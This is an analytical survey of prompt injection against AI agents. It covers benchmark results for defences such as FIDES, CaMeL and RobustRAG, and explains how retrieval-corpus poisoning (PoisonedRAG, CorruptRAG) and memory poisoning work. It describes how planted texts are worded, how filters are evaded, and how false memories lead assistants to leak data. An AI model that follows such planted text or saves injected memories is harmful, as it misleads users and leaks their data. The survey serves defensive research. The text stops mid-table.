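Most tests of these systems use the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of attacker goals, such as sending the attacker as much money as possible. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 629 cases, though *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number at over 900.

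In each case, the benchmark places an injection somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, then runs the agent. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated accounts and inboxes to check whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met. The benchmark uses code for this because the injection might also manipulate a language model acting as judge.

Costa and colleagues ran one of the benchmark's strongest fixed attacks against agents based on GPT-4o. 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against an agent using FIDES with its policies. When the researchers switched the policies off, 21 injections succeeded, about as many as the 20 that got past a tool filter. Hiding text in variables was therefore not enough, because the planning model could reveal the text and continue.

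The next table shows the percentage of user tasks each agent completed when there was no attack. The last column is a simple average of the four settings.

| Agent | Model | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | GPT-4o | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with policies | GPT-4o | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with policies | GPT-4o | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
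| Ordinary, no policies | o1 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | o1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

FIDES keeps more of the agent's usefulness than adding the same policies to an ordinary agent, and it does better with a better model. The loss is still large, averaging 23 percentage points with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Costa and colleagues also report a loss of only 6.3%, but this is with the policies off, when FIDES provides no guarantees.

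Newer models would probably avoid some of the failures, such as confusing one variable with another. Other failures are a deliberate result of restricting the agent. The right action depends on what the agent reads in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks. For example, an agent told to open a bill and follow its instructions has to act on untrusted text, as does Dana's assistant when she asks it to follow a supplier's steps for returning damaged stock.

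CaMeL shows a similar trade-off in tests by other researchers. Ji and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o without the policies that people must write by hand. On AgentDojo, the most effective of four attack templates succeeded 47.7% of the time against GPT-4o alone and 1.4% against CaMeL. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 31.0% to 7.2%. The attacker's tools there resemble ones that a user might want, which makes a harmful call harder to recognise. CaMeL and IsolateGPT, another system that plans first, lost the most usefulness of the defences tested.

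*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) uses new test cases because a recent model resisted all the older ones the researchers had selected, even without a defence. On the new cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but agents using CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. With a filter that uses a language model to look for injections, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 90% of the tasks. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may be a single successful attack. The paper also did not test the filter against an attacker who had studied it.

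*MetaPI* (2026), which turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, also used CaMeL with its default policy, which allows every tool call. Its tests and those of Ji and colleagues therefore measure CaMeL's fixed plan and its separation of models, but not its rules on data. They probably understate how secure CaMeL would be with good policies, and they don't measure how much work it takes to write those policies.

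The benchmark may favour agents that plan ahead. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, in which plans have to change, tasks take longer, and some third-party instructions are helpful. AgentDyn is closer to Dana's returns task, and a fixed plan is likely to be a bigger handicap there.

### What the guarantees leave open

FIDES guarantees limits on which actions untrusted text can cause and where labelled data can go. This guarantee assumes that the user's message, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Even when it holds, an attacker still has several options.

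A false statement can do harm even when no tool call breaks a policy. Suppose an email says that the paper supplier has changed its bank account. The quarantined model reports this accurately, Dana believes it, and she pays the attacker. In a milder case from AgentDojo, the injection only asks the agent to recommend a particular place to visit. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES doesn't protect against such attacks, and they exclude these attacks from their count of successful injections. *CapLite* reports the same weakness in its system on a travel task, where the injected sentence reached the final answer although the agent changed nothing. A program can mark such text as untrusted on the screen, but the user still has to decide whether to believe it.

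An injection can also succeed by controlling a single bit of information. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the assistant to check a hotel's reviews and book a room if the rating is above 4. Under FIDES, the quarantined model answers true or false, and the agent books the room if the answer is true. A malicious review that controlled the answer could cause the booking, but it couldn't make the agent send the user's passport details to a stranger.

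FIDES also does not stop all leaks through the agent's choice of action. If an agent opens one public page when a contract price is above $1,000 and another when it is below, anyone who can see the visits can tell whether the price is above $1,000. The letter-by-letter theft from Claude used the choice of links in a similar way. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any outside action once the agent had read something private.

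Every guarantee also depends on the labels being correct. For their test, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it trusts the names of attached files, for instance, an attacker can put the payload in a file name.

A label can also get lost when text moves from one system to another. In July, Willison described an attack by Håkon Måløy on Copilot for Word. Copilot followed hidden instructions in a source document and copied them into the document it was drafting, which could then infect other documents. To stop this, a label would have to follow the text into each new file and anything the agent saved to memory.

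The policies that restrict an agent can also be wrong. Ji and colleagues tested Progent, which checks tool calls against a set of rules. With handwritten rules, no attack succeeded on the two benchmarks they used. With rules generated by a language model, 2.7% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 6.3% on Agent Security Bench. The researchers also wrote attacks that disguise a harmful call as part of the user's task, which raised the success rate up to fourfold against systems with loose rules on tools and their inputs. Even when the rules are sound, the software that enforces them can have bugs. Another of their attacks exposed a previously unknown flaw in how one system isolated untrusted text.

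### Asking a person to approve

When a program can't decide whether an action is safe, it can ask the user. The Rule of Two relies on this for agents that need all three properties. But people tend to approve whatever an agent asks to do. Willison reports an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request in each session, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

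At that rate, approval lowers *q*₃ from 1 to 0.864, so about six in seven harmful actions would still go through. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own employer's files. On the other hand, the command was clearly dangerous, and a skilled attacker would make it look routine.

Anthropic used the study to support auto mode, which it says would have blocked 89% of the same commands. It also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 injection attempts against recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Rehberger published his attack on auto mode later the same month. Automatic review avoids the problem of human fatigue, but an attacker can study the reviewer and practise on a copy.

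People are likely to judge approval requests better when the requests are rare and easy to understand. Dana can check the recipient and text of one email a day more carefully than 50 commands in an hour. Labels could make requests rarer by limiting them to actions that would break a policy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful user may still miss data hidden in invisible characters, and that checking a message is much harder through a voice assistant than on a screen.

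### Limits on what the agent does

Unlike a cap on requests, a cap on the agent's own actions can limit the damage from a single-request attack. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of designs for agent software, applies rate limiting to outgoing calls as well as incoming requests. A token bucket works for both. If the bucket for sending email starts with five permits and gains one each hour, a hijacked agent can send at most 65 messages over a 60-hour weekend.

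Suppose an attacker hijacks Dana's assistant, which can also pay invoices and read customer records, and she doesn't notice for three hours. The table lists three ways the attacker might use that time.

| What the hijacked agent does | Total without a cap | Daily cap | Total with the cap | First loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the attacker $2,000 every minute | $360,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
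| Sends ten fraudulent emails a minute | 1,800 emails | 20 emails | 20 emails | One email |
| Leaks 100 customer records a minute | 18,000 records | 50 records | 50 records | One record |

The caps reduce the total by 98% or more, but the first payment, email and record still get through. Caps are most useful where the harm grows with the number of actions. They would not have stopped the theft of the contract, which takes only one email. A limit of five links per session would hinder the letter-by-letter theft, because the attacker would get only five letters of a name.

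The program has to keep count outside the model and across sessions, or the attacker could start again with each new conversation. It also helps to count across agents. If one hostile page hijacked 100 agents, each could pay out $4,000 without exceeding its own cap, for a total of $400,000. A company can set a shared limit for its own agents, but not for agents run by others that read the same page.

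A lower cap reduces the loss further but interferes with ordinary work. If Dana's genuine invoices come to $4,500 a day, the cap cannot go much below $5,000. Any cap that allows a payment also allows a theft, so to prevent the first loss, the company has to take away a permission. For instance, it could set the limit to zero for any bank account that its finance department has not approved and keep the $5,000 cap for approved accounts.

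## Planted documents in a retrieval corpus

An attacker who wants Dana's assistant to give her a false account number can plant one document in the company's retrieval corpus, where it has no effect until someone asks about its subject. The attack works if the search retrieves the document and the model then uses the false number in its answer.

### How a search chooses passages

Many retrieval systems compare texts by meaning. A small model called a retriever turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers. It is trained to give a question and the passages that answer it similar embeddings. The system splits documents into passages and stores an embedding for each. When a question arrives, the system computes its embedding, scores every passage against it, and puts the *k* highest-scoring passages into the context. Some agents search their saved memories this way.

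A common score is the dot product. If the question's embedding is (*u*₁, *u*₂, …) and the passage's is (*v*₁, *v*₂, …), the score is

*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + …

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and few of them have a simple meaning. Suppose instead that there are only two, which measure how much a text concerns the paper supplier and how much it concerns payment. Dana asks which bank account the company uses to pay the paper supplier, and the retriever turns her question into (0.8, 0.6). The corpus holds five passages.

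| Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger's email that repeats the question and gives a false account | (0.80, 0.55) | 0.97 |
| Payment clause in the supplier's contract | (0.70, 0.60) | 0.92 |
| Old invoice from the supplier | (0.60, 0.60) | 0.84 |
| Supplier's email about a late delivery | (0.90, 0.00) | 0.72 |
| Company policy on bank transfers | (0.10, 0.90) | 0.62 |

If *k* is 3, the model reads the stranger's email, the contract and the invoice. A vaguer email with the same false account and an embedding of (0.5, 0.5) would score 0.70 and come fourth, so the model would not read it. An email that contained only Dana's question would score highest, at 1.00, but would contain nothing false for the model to repeat.

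### PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these two requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means having a model answer from fetched passages. They describe PoisonedRAG as the first attack of its kind. It works like this:

1. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer.
2. The attacker's own language model writes a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer.
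3. The attacker asks a model the question with only that passage as context. If it doesn't give the false answer, the attacker generates another passage. This took between one and three attempts on average.
4. The attacker puts the question itself in front of the passage, because the text most similar to a question is the question.
5. The attacker makes five such texts and gets them into the corpus.

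None of these steps involves querying the target system.

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three benchmarks, with corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages and 100 questions each. The attack made Google's PaLM 2 give the false answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. They also tried texts that met only one of the conditions. The table gives their results on Natural Questions, again with five texts per question.

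| Planted text | Share of planted texts fetched | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer, with the question in it | 73% | 62% |
| The question, then the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The search fetched only five passages for each question, so the planted texts took up nearly all the context and the model rarely received a correct one. The attack succeeded less often when the search fetched more than five.

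An outsider can plant text in a public corpus by editing Wikipedia or publishing web pages. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Planting text in a company's private corpus may require an insider, unless the company indexes email from strangers, as in Zenity's exercise with Copilot.

### One document per question

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) argues that planting five texts per question takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. Its attack, CorruptRAG, plants only one. The text repeats the question, then states that the correct answer is out of date and that newer data support the false one. The attack succeeded 84% to 98% of the time on the same three benchmarks with four GPT models, all from 2024 or earlier. The basic version of PoisonedRAG,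 limited to one text, succeeded 52% to 83% of the time.

One planted text can be enough partly because few of the passages retrieved with it are relevant. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant. When they added more correct passages, PoisonedRAG's success rate with one text fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%. CorruptRAG's text gives the model a reason to disregard passages that contradict it.

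Researchers disagree about how best to write such a text. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, use a passage of at most 100 words that names the correct answer, denies it and gives a reason. They found that the denial had the most influence. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, argue that recent models tend to resist open contradiction. Their text presents the correct answer as what the records used to show, then reports an official correction. The best wording probably depends on the model. DenialRAG did best on Mistral 7B, a small open model, but other attacks beat it on some of the eight models tested.

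The attacker in Zhao and colleagues' paper first asks the target system six questions to learn which sources it trusts and where its evidence has gaps. The attacker then drafts and tests the text on private models, plants it once, and asks a seventh question to see whether it worked. Against a small Llama model, the attack succeeded on 82% of questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and 40% from MS MARCO. The example bucket holds ten permits, so it would let all seven questions through at once.

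Some of the published success rates are probably too high. PoisonedRAG and DenialRAG count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the model mentions it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one PoisonedRAG text for each of 100 HotpotQA questions. The attack succeeded 60 times by that rule, but a language model acting as judge classed only 35 responses as endorsing the false answer and nine as uncertain. When Zou and colleagues checked their results by hand, their count differed little from the rule's, probably because five planted texts per question left the model with little reason to doubt them. Zhao and colleagues used a judge, so their figures should be less inflated.

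The questions in these benchmarks are about public facts, which a model may already know from training. Dana's model doesn't know her supplier's bank account from training, so it may be easier to mislead.

### Planted falsehoods and planted instructions

A planted document can contain an instruction or only a false statement, and defences against injection are mostly designed for instructions. Spotlighting, for example, tells the model to treat outside text as information. This does not help against a document that gives a false bank account number, because the attacker wants the model to treat that number as information.

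Zhang and colleagues tested a language model that checked texts for injections on both planted instructions and CorruptRAG's texts. The model caught 95% of the planted instructions, reducing their success rate to 6%. It caught 10% of CorruptRAG's texts, which still succeeded at least 92% of the time, and wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless texts in the same test. A defensive prompt reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 78% to 63% but made almost no difference to CorruptRAG's.

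Many evaluations would not detect this weakness. Ji and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent makes the tool calls the attacker wanted. A defence could get a perfect score on that measure and still pass every false account number on to the user.

The wording of a false sentence about a new bank account may not show that it is false. To find out, the program or a person has to compare the sentence with other evidence or consider its source.

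### Deciding what enters the corpus

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences, all of which act when someone asks a question, after the planted document has entered the corpus. Each reduced the attack's success, but none stopped every attack in every setting.

A company can act earlier by controlling who may add documents. Dana's company could store incoming email separately from the contracts and invoices that its finance department has filed. If the assistant searches only the finance store when asked about bank accounts, it can't retrieve the stranger's email. It would also miss a genuine notice of a new account until someone in finance had checked and filed it, but that delay is probably worth accepting.

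This requires a reliable record of each document's provenance, or where it came from. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) assumes that the program ties every document to an authenticated source when adding it to the corpus, and ignores any claims in the document about itself. If a stranger sends an email claiming to be from the finance department, the program still treats it as a stranger's email.

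When a company can't exclude outside documents, it can rank them lower. Suppose the program multiplies the score of any outside email by 0.5. The planted email's score falls from 0.97 to 0.49, and the top three are now the contract, the invoice and the policy on bank transfers. With a weight of 0.8, the planted email would score 0.78 and still come third. A lower weight gives more protection but also hides more of the suppliers' genuine emails.

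Source ranking fails if an intruder takes over a trusted source, such as the supplier's own mailbox. Kumar and Sahaym don't consider attacks that use fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources. They also note that an attacker may try to get honest sources marked down. Their experiments don't show how much source ranking helps in practice, because the planted documents in their test data could be identified by source alone.

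### Filters for suspicious passages

Filters that remove planted passages often get close to perfect results in published tests, but Kumar and Sahaym attribute much of this success to how researchers build the test attacks. PoisonedRAG's code puts the whole target question at the start of every planted text, which makes the texts easy to spot. Of 21 published evaluations, at least eight used texts that contained the question, and another five used texts with a telltale length or repetition.

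To test the effect, the researchers rebuilt RAGuard, a filter that checks how predictable a passage's wording is and how closely the passage resembles the question. It missed 19.1% of PoisonedRAG's original texts. When they deleted only the question from each text, it missed 76.3%. The search still retrieved 93% of the shortened texts, so an attacker loses little by leaving the question out.

A small change in the attack can also make a filter's threshold useless. Kumar and Sahaym trained a filter that caught every planted text in a medical corpus. After they padded those texts to normal length with shuffled words, it missed 98.6%. The filter still tended to score planted texts as more suspicious than clean ones, and a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms would have reduced the share it missed to 32.1%. But an operator would have to know about the new attack to choose that threshold. An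 attacker who knew how the filter worked got 97.7% of planted documents past it.

Each false alarm removes evidence that the model may need. One filter in the tests, which looks for passages that contradict each other, discarded 42% of the clean passages. The first stage of another filter, TrustRAG, discarded 24%. Twelve of the 21 published evaluations give no false-alarm rate for the threshold they used.

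Some detectors look for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores, which works only while most of the retrieved passages are genuine. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, one such detector stopped 59 of 60 responses containing the false answer when one of the five passages was planted, but none when all five were.

TrustRAG, which filters passages and then has the model resolve any remaining conflicts, did better in their tests than its false alarms might suggest. With one planted passage, it reduced the number of HotpotQA responses that endorsed the false answer from 35 to 11 out of 100. Simply telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the number from 35 to 61.

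Another defence, ASTUTE, has the model compare the retrieved passages with what it already knows. In Zhao and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, it reduced their attack's success rate from 82% to 30%. It would probably help much less with a supplier's bank account number, which the model has no other way of knowing.

### Answering from each passage separately

CorruptRAG's text can discredit the other passages because the model reads them all together. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a defence that prevents this by having the model answer the question from each retrieved passage alone (ten by default), or reply that it doesn't know. Ordinary code then combines the answers, taking a vote if the question is multiple-choice.

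Suppose an attacker plants *j* of the *k* passages, pushing out the *j* lowest-ranked genuine ones. Among the *k* − *j* genuine passages that remain, *a* produce the right answer and *b* produce the most common wrong answer. The planted passages can't change any of these votes, because the model never reads them alongside the genuine passages. At worst, all *j* of them vote for that wrong answer and raise its total to *b* + *j*. The right answer therefore wins whenever

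*a* > *b* + *j*.

An answer that leads by two votes from genuine passages still wins if one passage is planted, whatever the planted text contains and however much the attacker knows about the defence.

If Dana's assistant takes a vote among her five passages, the contract and the invoice give the right account, the stranger's email gives the false one, and the other two give no answer. The right account wins two votes to one. The email counts as only one vote, even if it says that every earlier document is out of date.

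An attacker who can rewrite existing passages is in a stronger position, because each rewrite can remove a vote for the right answer as well as add one for a wrong answer. That can reduce the lead by two, so the right answer is safe only if its original lead is more than 2*j*.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because two correct answers may use different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The model then answers the question from the surviving keywords, without seeing the passages. In another version, the model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and RobustRAG adds up the probabilities for each token. A probability can't exceed 1, so one passage can add at most 1 to a token's total.

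Xiang and colleagues can calculate for each question whether any planted passage could make the final answer wrong. The table shows their results for Mistral 7B with one planted passage among ten, using the keyword version for short answers.

| Test | Correct without an attack | Guaranteed correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81% | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 71% | 38% |
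| Natural Questions, short answers | 61% | 26% |

The guarantee covers only a minority of the short-answer questions, but it holds even against attacks not yet invented. RobustRAG did better than the guarantee requires against the two existing attacks the researchers tried. On short-answer questions, those attacks succeeded up to 97% of the time without RobustRAG and at most 15% of the time with it.

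When there is no attack, RobustRAG's effect on answer quality depends on the task. Ordinary retrieval answered 69% of the short-answer RealtimeQA questions correctly. The keyword version of RobustRAG did slightly better, while the version that adds probabilities got 62%. For short biographies, a quality score out of 100 fell from 78.4 with ordinary retrieval to between 63.4 and 71.2 with RobustRAG, depending on the version. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer.

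### When the vote fails

The vote can't protect an answer that only one genuine passage supports. If the contract were the only document with the right account number, the planted email would tie with it at one vote each. This could happen often, because Zhang and colleagues found few relevant passages for most questions. The problem may be worse in a company's own records than in Wikipedia, because a price or an account number may appear in only one file.

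The keyword version has a similar weakness. By default, it keeps a keyword that appears in at least 20% of the answers given or in three answers, whichever is fewer. When all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in two answers, so a single planted passage can't introduce a new one. But when only five do, one answer is enough, and the planted keyword is kept.

This may partly explain why a version of the keyword method performed worse in Dahal and Xiong's tests, which fetched five passages instead of ten. With one planted passage, the method reduced the share of Natural Questions responses that endorsed the false answer from 42% to 20%. On HotpotQA, the share was about 38% with the method, no better than the 35% without a defence. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage, and a model that reads each passage alone can't combine them. Xiang and colleagues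 had left such questions for future work. With five planted passages, the method failed on more than half the questions in both benchmarks.

A vote is also weak evidence when the passages share a source. Suppose an intruder takes over the paper supplier's mailbox and sends three emails with a new account number. If the search fetches all three along with the contract and the invoice, the false account wins by three votes to two. A single document may be enough, because programs split long documents before they index them. In one test, Zou and colleagues divided Wikipedia articles into 100-word passages. At that length, a 500-word document yields five passages and potentially five votes.

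The program can reduce this problem by giving each source one vote, however many passages it supplied. The program must then identify which passages share a source, but an attacker with several accounts can pose as several sources. Honest sources can also share a mistake, for instance if they all copied it from the same press release.

### What a limit on uploads can do

Suppose a company limits how many documents each account may add to the corpus, using a token bucket that holds five permits and gains five a day. To corrupt the answer to one question, an attacker needs one upload with CorruptRAG or five with PoisonedRAG, and a full bucket allows either immediately.

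The limit matters more to an attacker with many targets, because these attacks need separate texts for each question. For 100 questions, CorruptRAG needs 100 uploads, which would take one account 19 days. PoisonedRAG needs 500, which would take 99 days. That gives the operator time to notice, unless the attacker spreads the uploads over several accounts. An upload limit also discourages attackers from testing drafts in the live corpus, but Zhao and colleagues' attacker tests them on private models.

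An attacker can plant a document in a corpus without uploading it. If the company crawls web pages or indexes incoming mail, its own software adds the document, so a limit on users' uploads doesn't apply.

Planted documents also accumulate. An attacker restricted to one upload a day can still have five texts in the corpus four days after the first, and they stay there until someone removes them. For a system that takes votes, limiting how many of the passages fetched for a question may come from one source is therefore more useful. If that limit is one, an attacker with a single account gets at most one vote, however many documents the account has uploaded. The right answer then wins whenever it leads by at least two votes among the genuine passages.

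## How one text poisons an agent's memory

A planted document affects an answer only when the search fetches it. If the assistant saves a note about what it has read, a false account number or a hidden instruction can outlast the document. Suppose the stranger's email to Dana contains a passage that claims to describe her preferences. According to the passage, she likes a copy of every supplier contract to go to an outside archive, and the archive's address belongs to the stranger. The attack could go like this:

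1. The assistant reads the text. Dana asks for a summary of her new mail, and the program adds the email to the context.
2. The assistant writes a memory. The model treats the passage as something worth remembering, and the program saves a note that Dana wants contracts copied to that address.
3. The note lies unused. The session ends and the program discards the context. For three weeks Dana asks about parcels and meetings, and she may delete the email in the meantime.
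4. The program retrieves the note. Dana asks the assistant to file a new contract, and the program loads the note because it concerns contracts.
5. The agent acts. The model follows what looks like Dana's own preference and sends the contract to the stranger.

The injection in the email only has to make the model save a note, which looks much less dangerous than sending a contract to a stranger. By the time the model sends the contract, the email is no longer in its context.

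Let *w* be the chance that the assistant writes the memory, *r* the chance that a later session retrieves it, and *u* the chance that the agent then acts on it. The chance that one later request leads to harm is *w* × *r* × *u*. The write happens once, but every later session gives the other two stages another chance. If the sessions are independent, the chance of harm within *S* of them is

*w* × (1 − (1 − *ru*)ˢ).

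With *w* at 40% and *ru* at 5%, this is 26% after 20 sessions and almost 40% after 100. It never exceeds *w*, so an assistant that rarely saves hostile text stays fairly safe however long Dana uses it.

### Four ways to store a memory

The three chances depend on how the program stores memories. Piet, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo*, compared four common designs.

| Design | What the program saves | What a later session loads |
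|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | Notes that the model adds with a memory tool | The whole list |
| Extracted facts | Short facts that a separate model draws from each exchange | The ten facts closest to the request |
| Searchable history | The conversation, cut into pieces of 512 characters | The eight pieces closest to the request |
| Long context | The whole conversation | As much of the recent conversation as fits |

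The explicit list resembles the memory in ChatGPT and Claude. To poison it, an attacker has to get the model to call the memory tool. Dana can read the list and might notice a strange entry, but every session loads the whole list, so *r* is 1.

With a searchable history, the program saves the conversation automatically instead of letting the model choose what to keep. This includes the assistant's summary of the stranger's email, so if the summary repeats the payload, the payload is saved too. Like a planted document, it must then rank high enough in a search to be retrieved. Users often have no way to see what such a history contains.

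If the memory stores extracted facts, another model processes the email before anything is saved. That model may drop the payload or rewrite it as a concise statement about Dana. A long context keeps everything, including hostile text, until newer conversation pushes it out.

### Why a saved note gets more trust than an email

In OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, the system prompt ranks highest and tool results, such as the stranger's email, rank lowest. When the assistant saves a note drawn from the email, the program typically puts that note in the system prompt of later sessions. The stranger's claim then moves, unchecked, from the least trusted part of the context to the most trusted. Piet and colleagues point out that training against injection can help the attacker at this stage, because it teaches the model to follow its system prompt.

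The note also lacks the signs that might have exposed the email as an attack. The email has an unknown sender, and the program can scan it with a filter or mark it as outside text. The note is a short sentence about Dana in the assistant's own words, and a filter that checks only tool results will not examine it.

Products differ in how they present memories to the model. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) reconstructs how several assistants do this, partly from system prompts that others had extracted and published. In these reconstructions, both Claude's and ChatGPT's memories are in system messages, but Claude's prompt includes a warning that memories may be malicious.

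### From a document to a false memory

Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether a document could make an assistant save a false memory about its user. The attacker in their tests controlled only the document and couldn't see the memory or take part in later sessions. The researchers used one language model to propose wordings for the payload and another to explain why attempts failed, until they had a template that worked with many documents and many false memories.

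The researchers tested the template on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. In the other 200, the memory was meant to change what an agent does, for instance by making the agent upload exported files to the attacker's address.

To measure the later stages separately, they put 400 false memories into memory stores themselves instead of relying on each assistant to save them. They included harmless memories too, then started new sessions. Half of the requests in those sessions were about a related topic. Another model chose which memories to load. The table gives the results for memories meant to change an agent's actions, with each model saving its own memories through a tool. The "acted on" columns cover sessions in which the false memory was in the context.

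| Model | Written | Retrieved, related request | Acted on, related request | Retrieved, unrelated request | Acted on, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 14% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 13% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 18% | 12% |
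| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 15% | 11% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 6.5% of these memories, but acted on 60% of them when they were already in its memory and the request was related. The two figures aren't directly comparable because writing a note and carrying out a task are different tests, but they suggest that a model can recognise a hostile instruction in a document and miss it in its own notes.

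Sonnet was also much less careful about false preferences and personal details, saving 64.2% of them. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8%. These memories influenced between 42% (GPT-5.4) and 85% (DeepSeek) of answers in related conversations, but at most 6% in unrelated ones. A false preference looks like something an assistant should remember, whereas an instruction to upload files may trigger a refusal. An attacker may therefore do better with a note that the paper supplier has a new bank account than with one telling the assistant to send money.

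The program around the model also affects the write rate. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers gave it Claude's or Gemini's layout for documents and memory tools. In another test, a separate model wrote the memories after seeing only the user's question and the assistant's answer, so the payload could reach the memory only by influencing the answer. GPT-5.5's write rate for agent actions then fell from 91.5% to 46.5%. In a smaller comparison of five such memory-writing models, the share of false memories saved ranged from 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

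Users seldom got a warning. When GPT-5.5 saved nothing, it almost always answered the question without mentioning the hostile text. When Sonnet saved nothing, it explicitly refused in 42% of cases for preferences and 61% for agent actions, which at least alerted the user to a problem with the document. When Sonnet saved a false memory, its reply typically included "Memory saved!", so an attentive user could have noticed.

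### Multiplying the stages

For GPT-5.5 and a related request to an agent, the three rates give

0.915 × 0.96 × 0.79 = 0.69.

The same calculation gives 50% for preferences and personal details. Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated end-to-end rates that combine the stages. Across the six models, these rates range from 3.0% to 66.0% for agent actions and from 41.0% to 73.9% for preferences and personal details. The 50% is within the range for preferences and personal details, but the 69% for agent actions is slightly above the highest rate for any model.

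Multiplying averages can overstate the risk when the memories that are easiest to write are the ones agents use least. Suppose an assistant always writes one kind of memory but acts on it half the time, and writes another kind half the time but always acts on it. Both averages are 75%, so multiplying them gives 56%, but each kind succeeds 50% of the time. In these tests, memories meant to leak data were similarly among the hardest to write, yet every model acted on them more often than on the other kinds. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since each rate for related requests comes from only 100 sessions.

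For an unrelated request, GPT-5.5's rates multiply to only 1.5%, but this depends on a model choosing the relevant memories. If the program loads the whole list each time, retrieval is certain and the product rises to 12%. Searching by similarity may not help much either. In a store of 40 to 60 memories, a search that returned only the closest five still fetched the false memory for 98% to 99% of unrelated requests to agents. The same search fetched false preferences in only 3% to 6% of unrelated conversations. The researchers attribute the higher rate for agents to the close resemblance between requests to agents and instructions about how an agent should work.

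Unrelated requests can matter because there are many of them. If GPT-5.5 has a false memory in its context in every session and acts on it in 13% of unrelated sessions, 50 such sessions would produce 6.5 harmful actions on average. The 13% is an average across many different memories, though. An instruction to copy every outgoing file could apply to almost any task, but one about contracts might never affect a question about parcels.

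The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. This shows that the attacks also work outside the researchers' reconstructed layouts, but the rates don't estimate how often a new attack would succeed, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

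### One email and 100 harmless sessions

Piet and colleagues tested a simulated email assistant much like Dana's, with tools to search an inbox and to send, reply to and forward messages. The attacker sends one email. Its payload is meant to stay in memory until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, and then make the assistant email the user's message to the attacker.

An automated search rewrote the email for each subject and each memory design. It ran every draft on a training copy of the assistant, scored the result and improved the best drafts. The researchers tested the finished emails on four new cases for each of five subjects. Their attacker knows the assistant's system prompt and memory design, and a real attacker could learn some of this by building a similar assistant. The attacker learns nothing from the victim's assistant until stolen data arrives. Because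 all the practice runs on the training copy, the victim's rate limiter can't count it.

In the main test, the assistant read the email, went through 100 harmless sessions and then received a message containing private details. The table shows how often it sent those details to the attacker when it had no memory defences.

| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5, with emails written for GPT-5 mini |
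|---|---|---|---|
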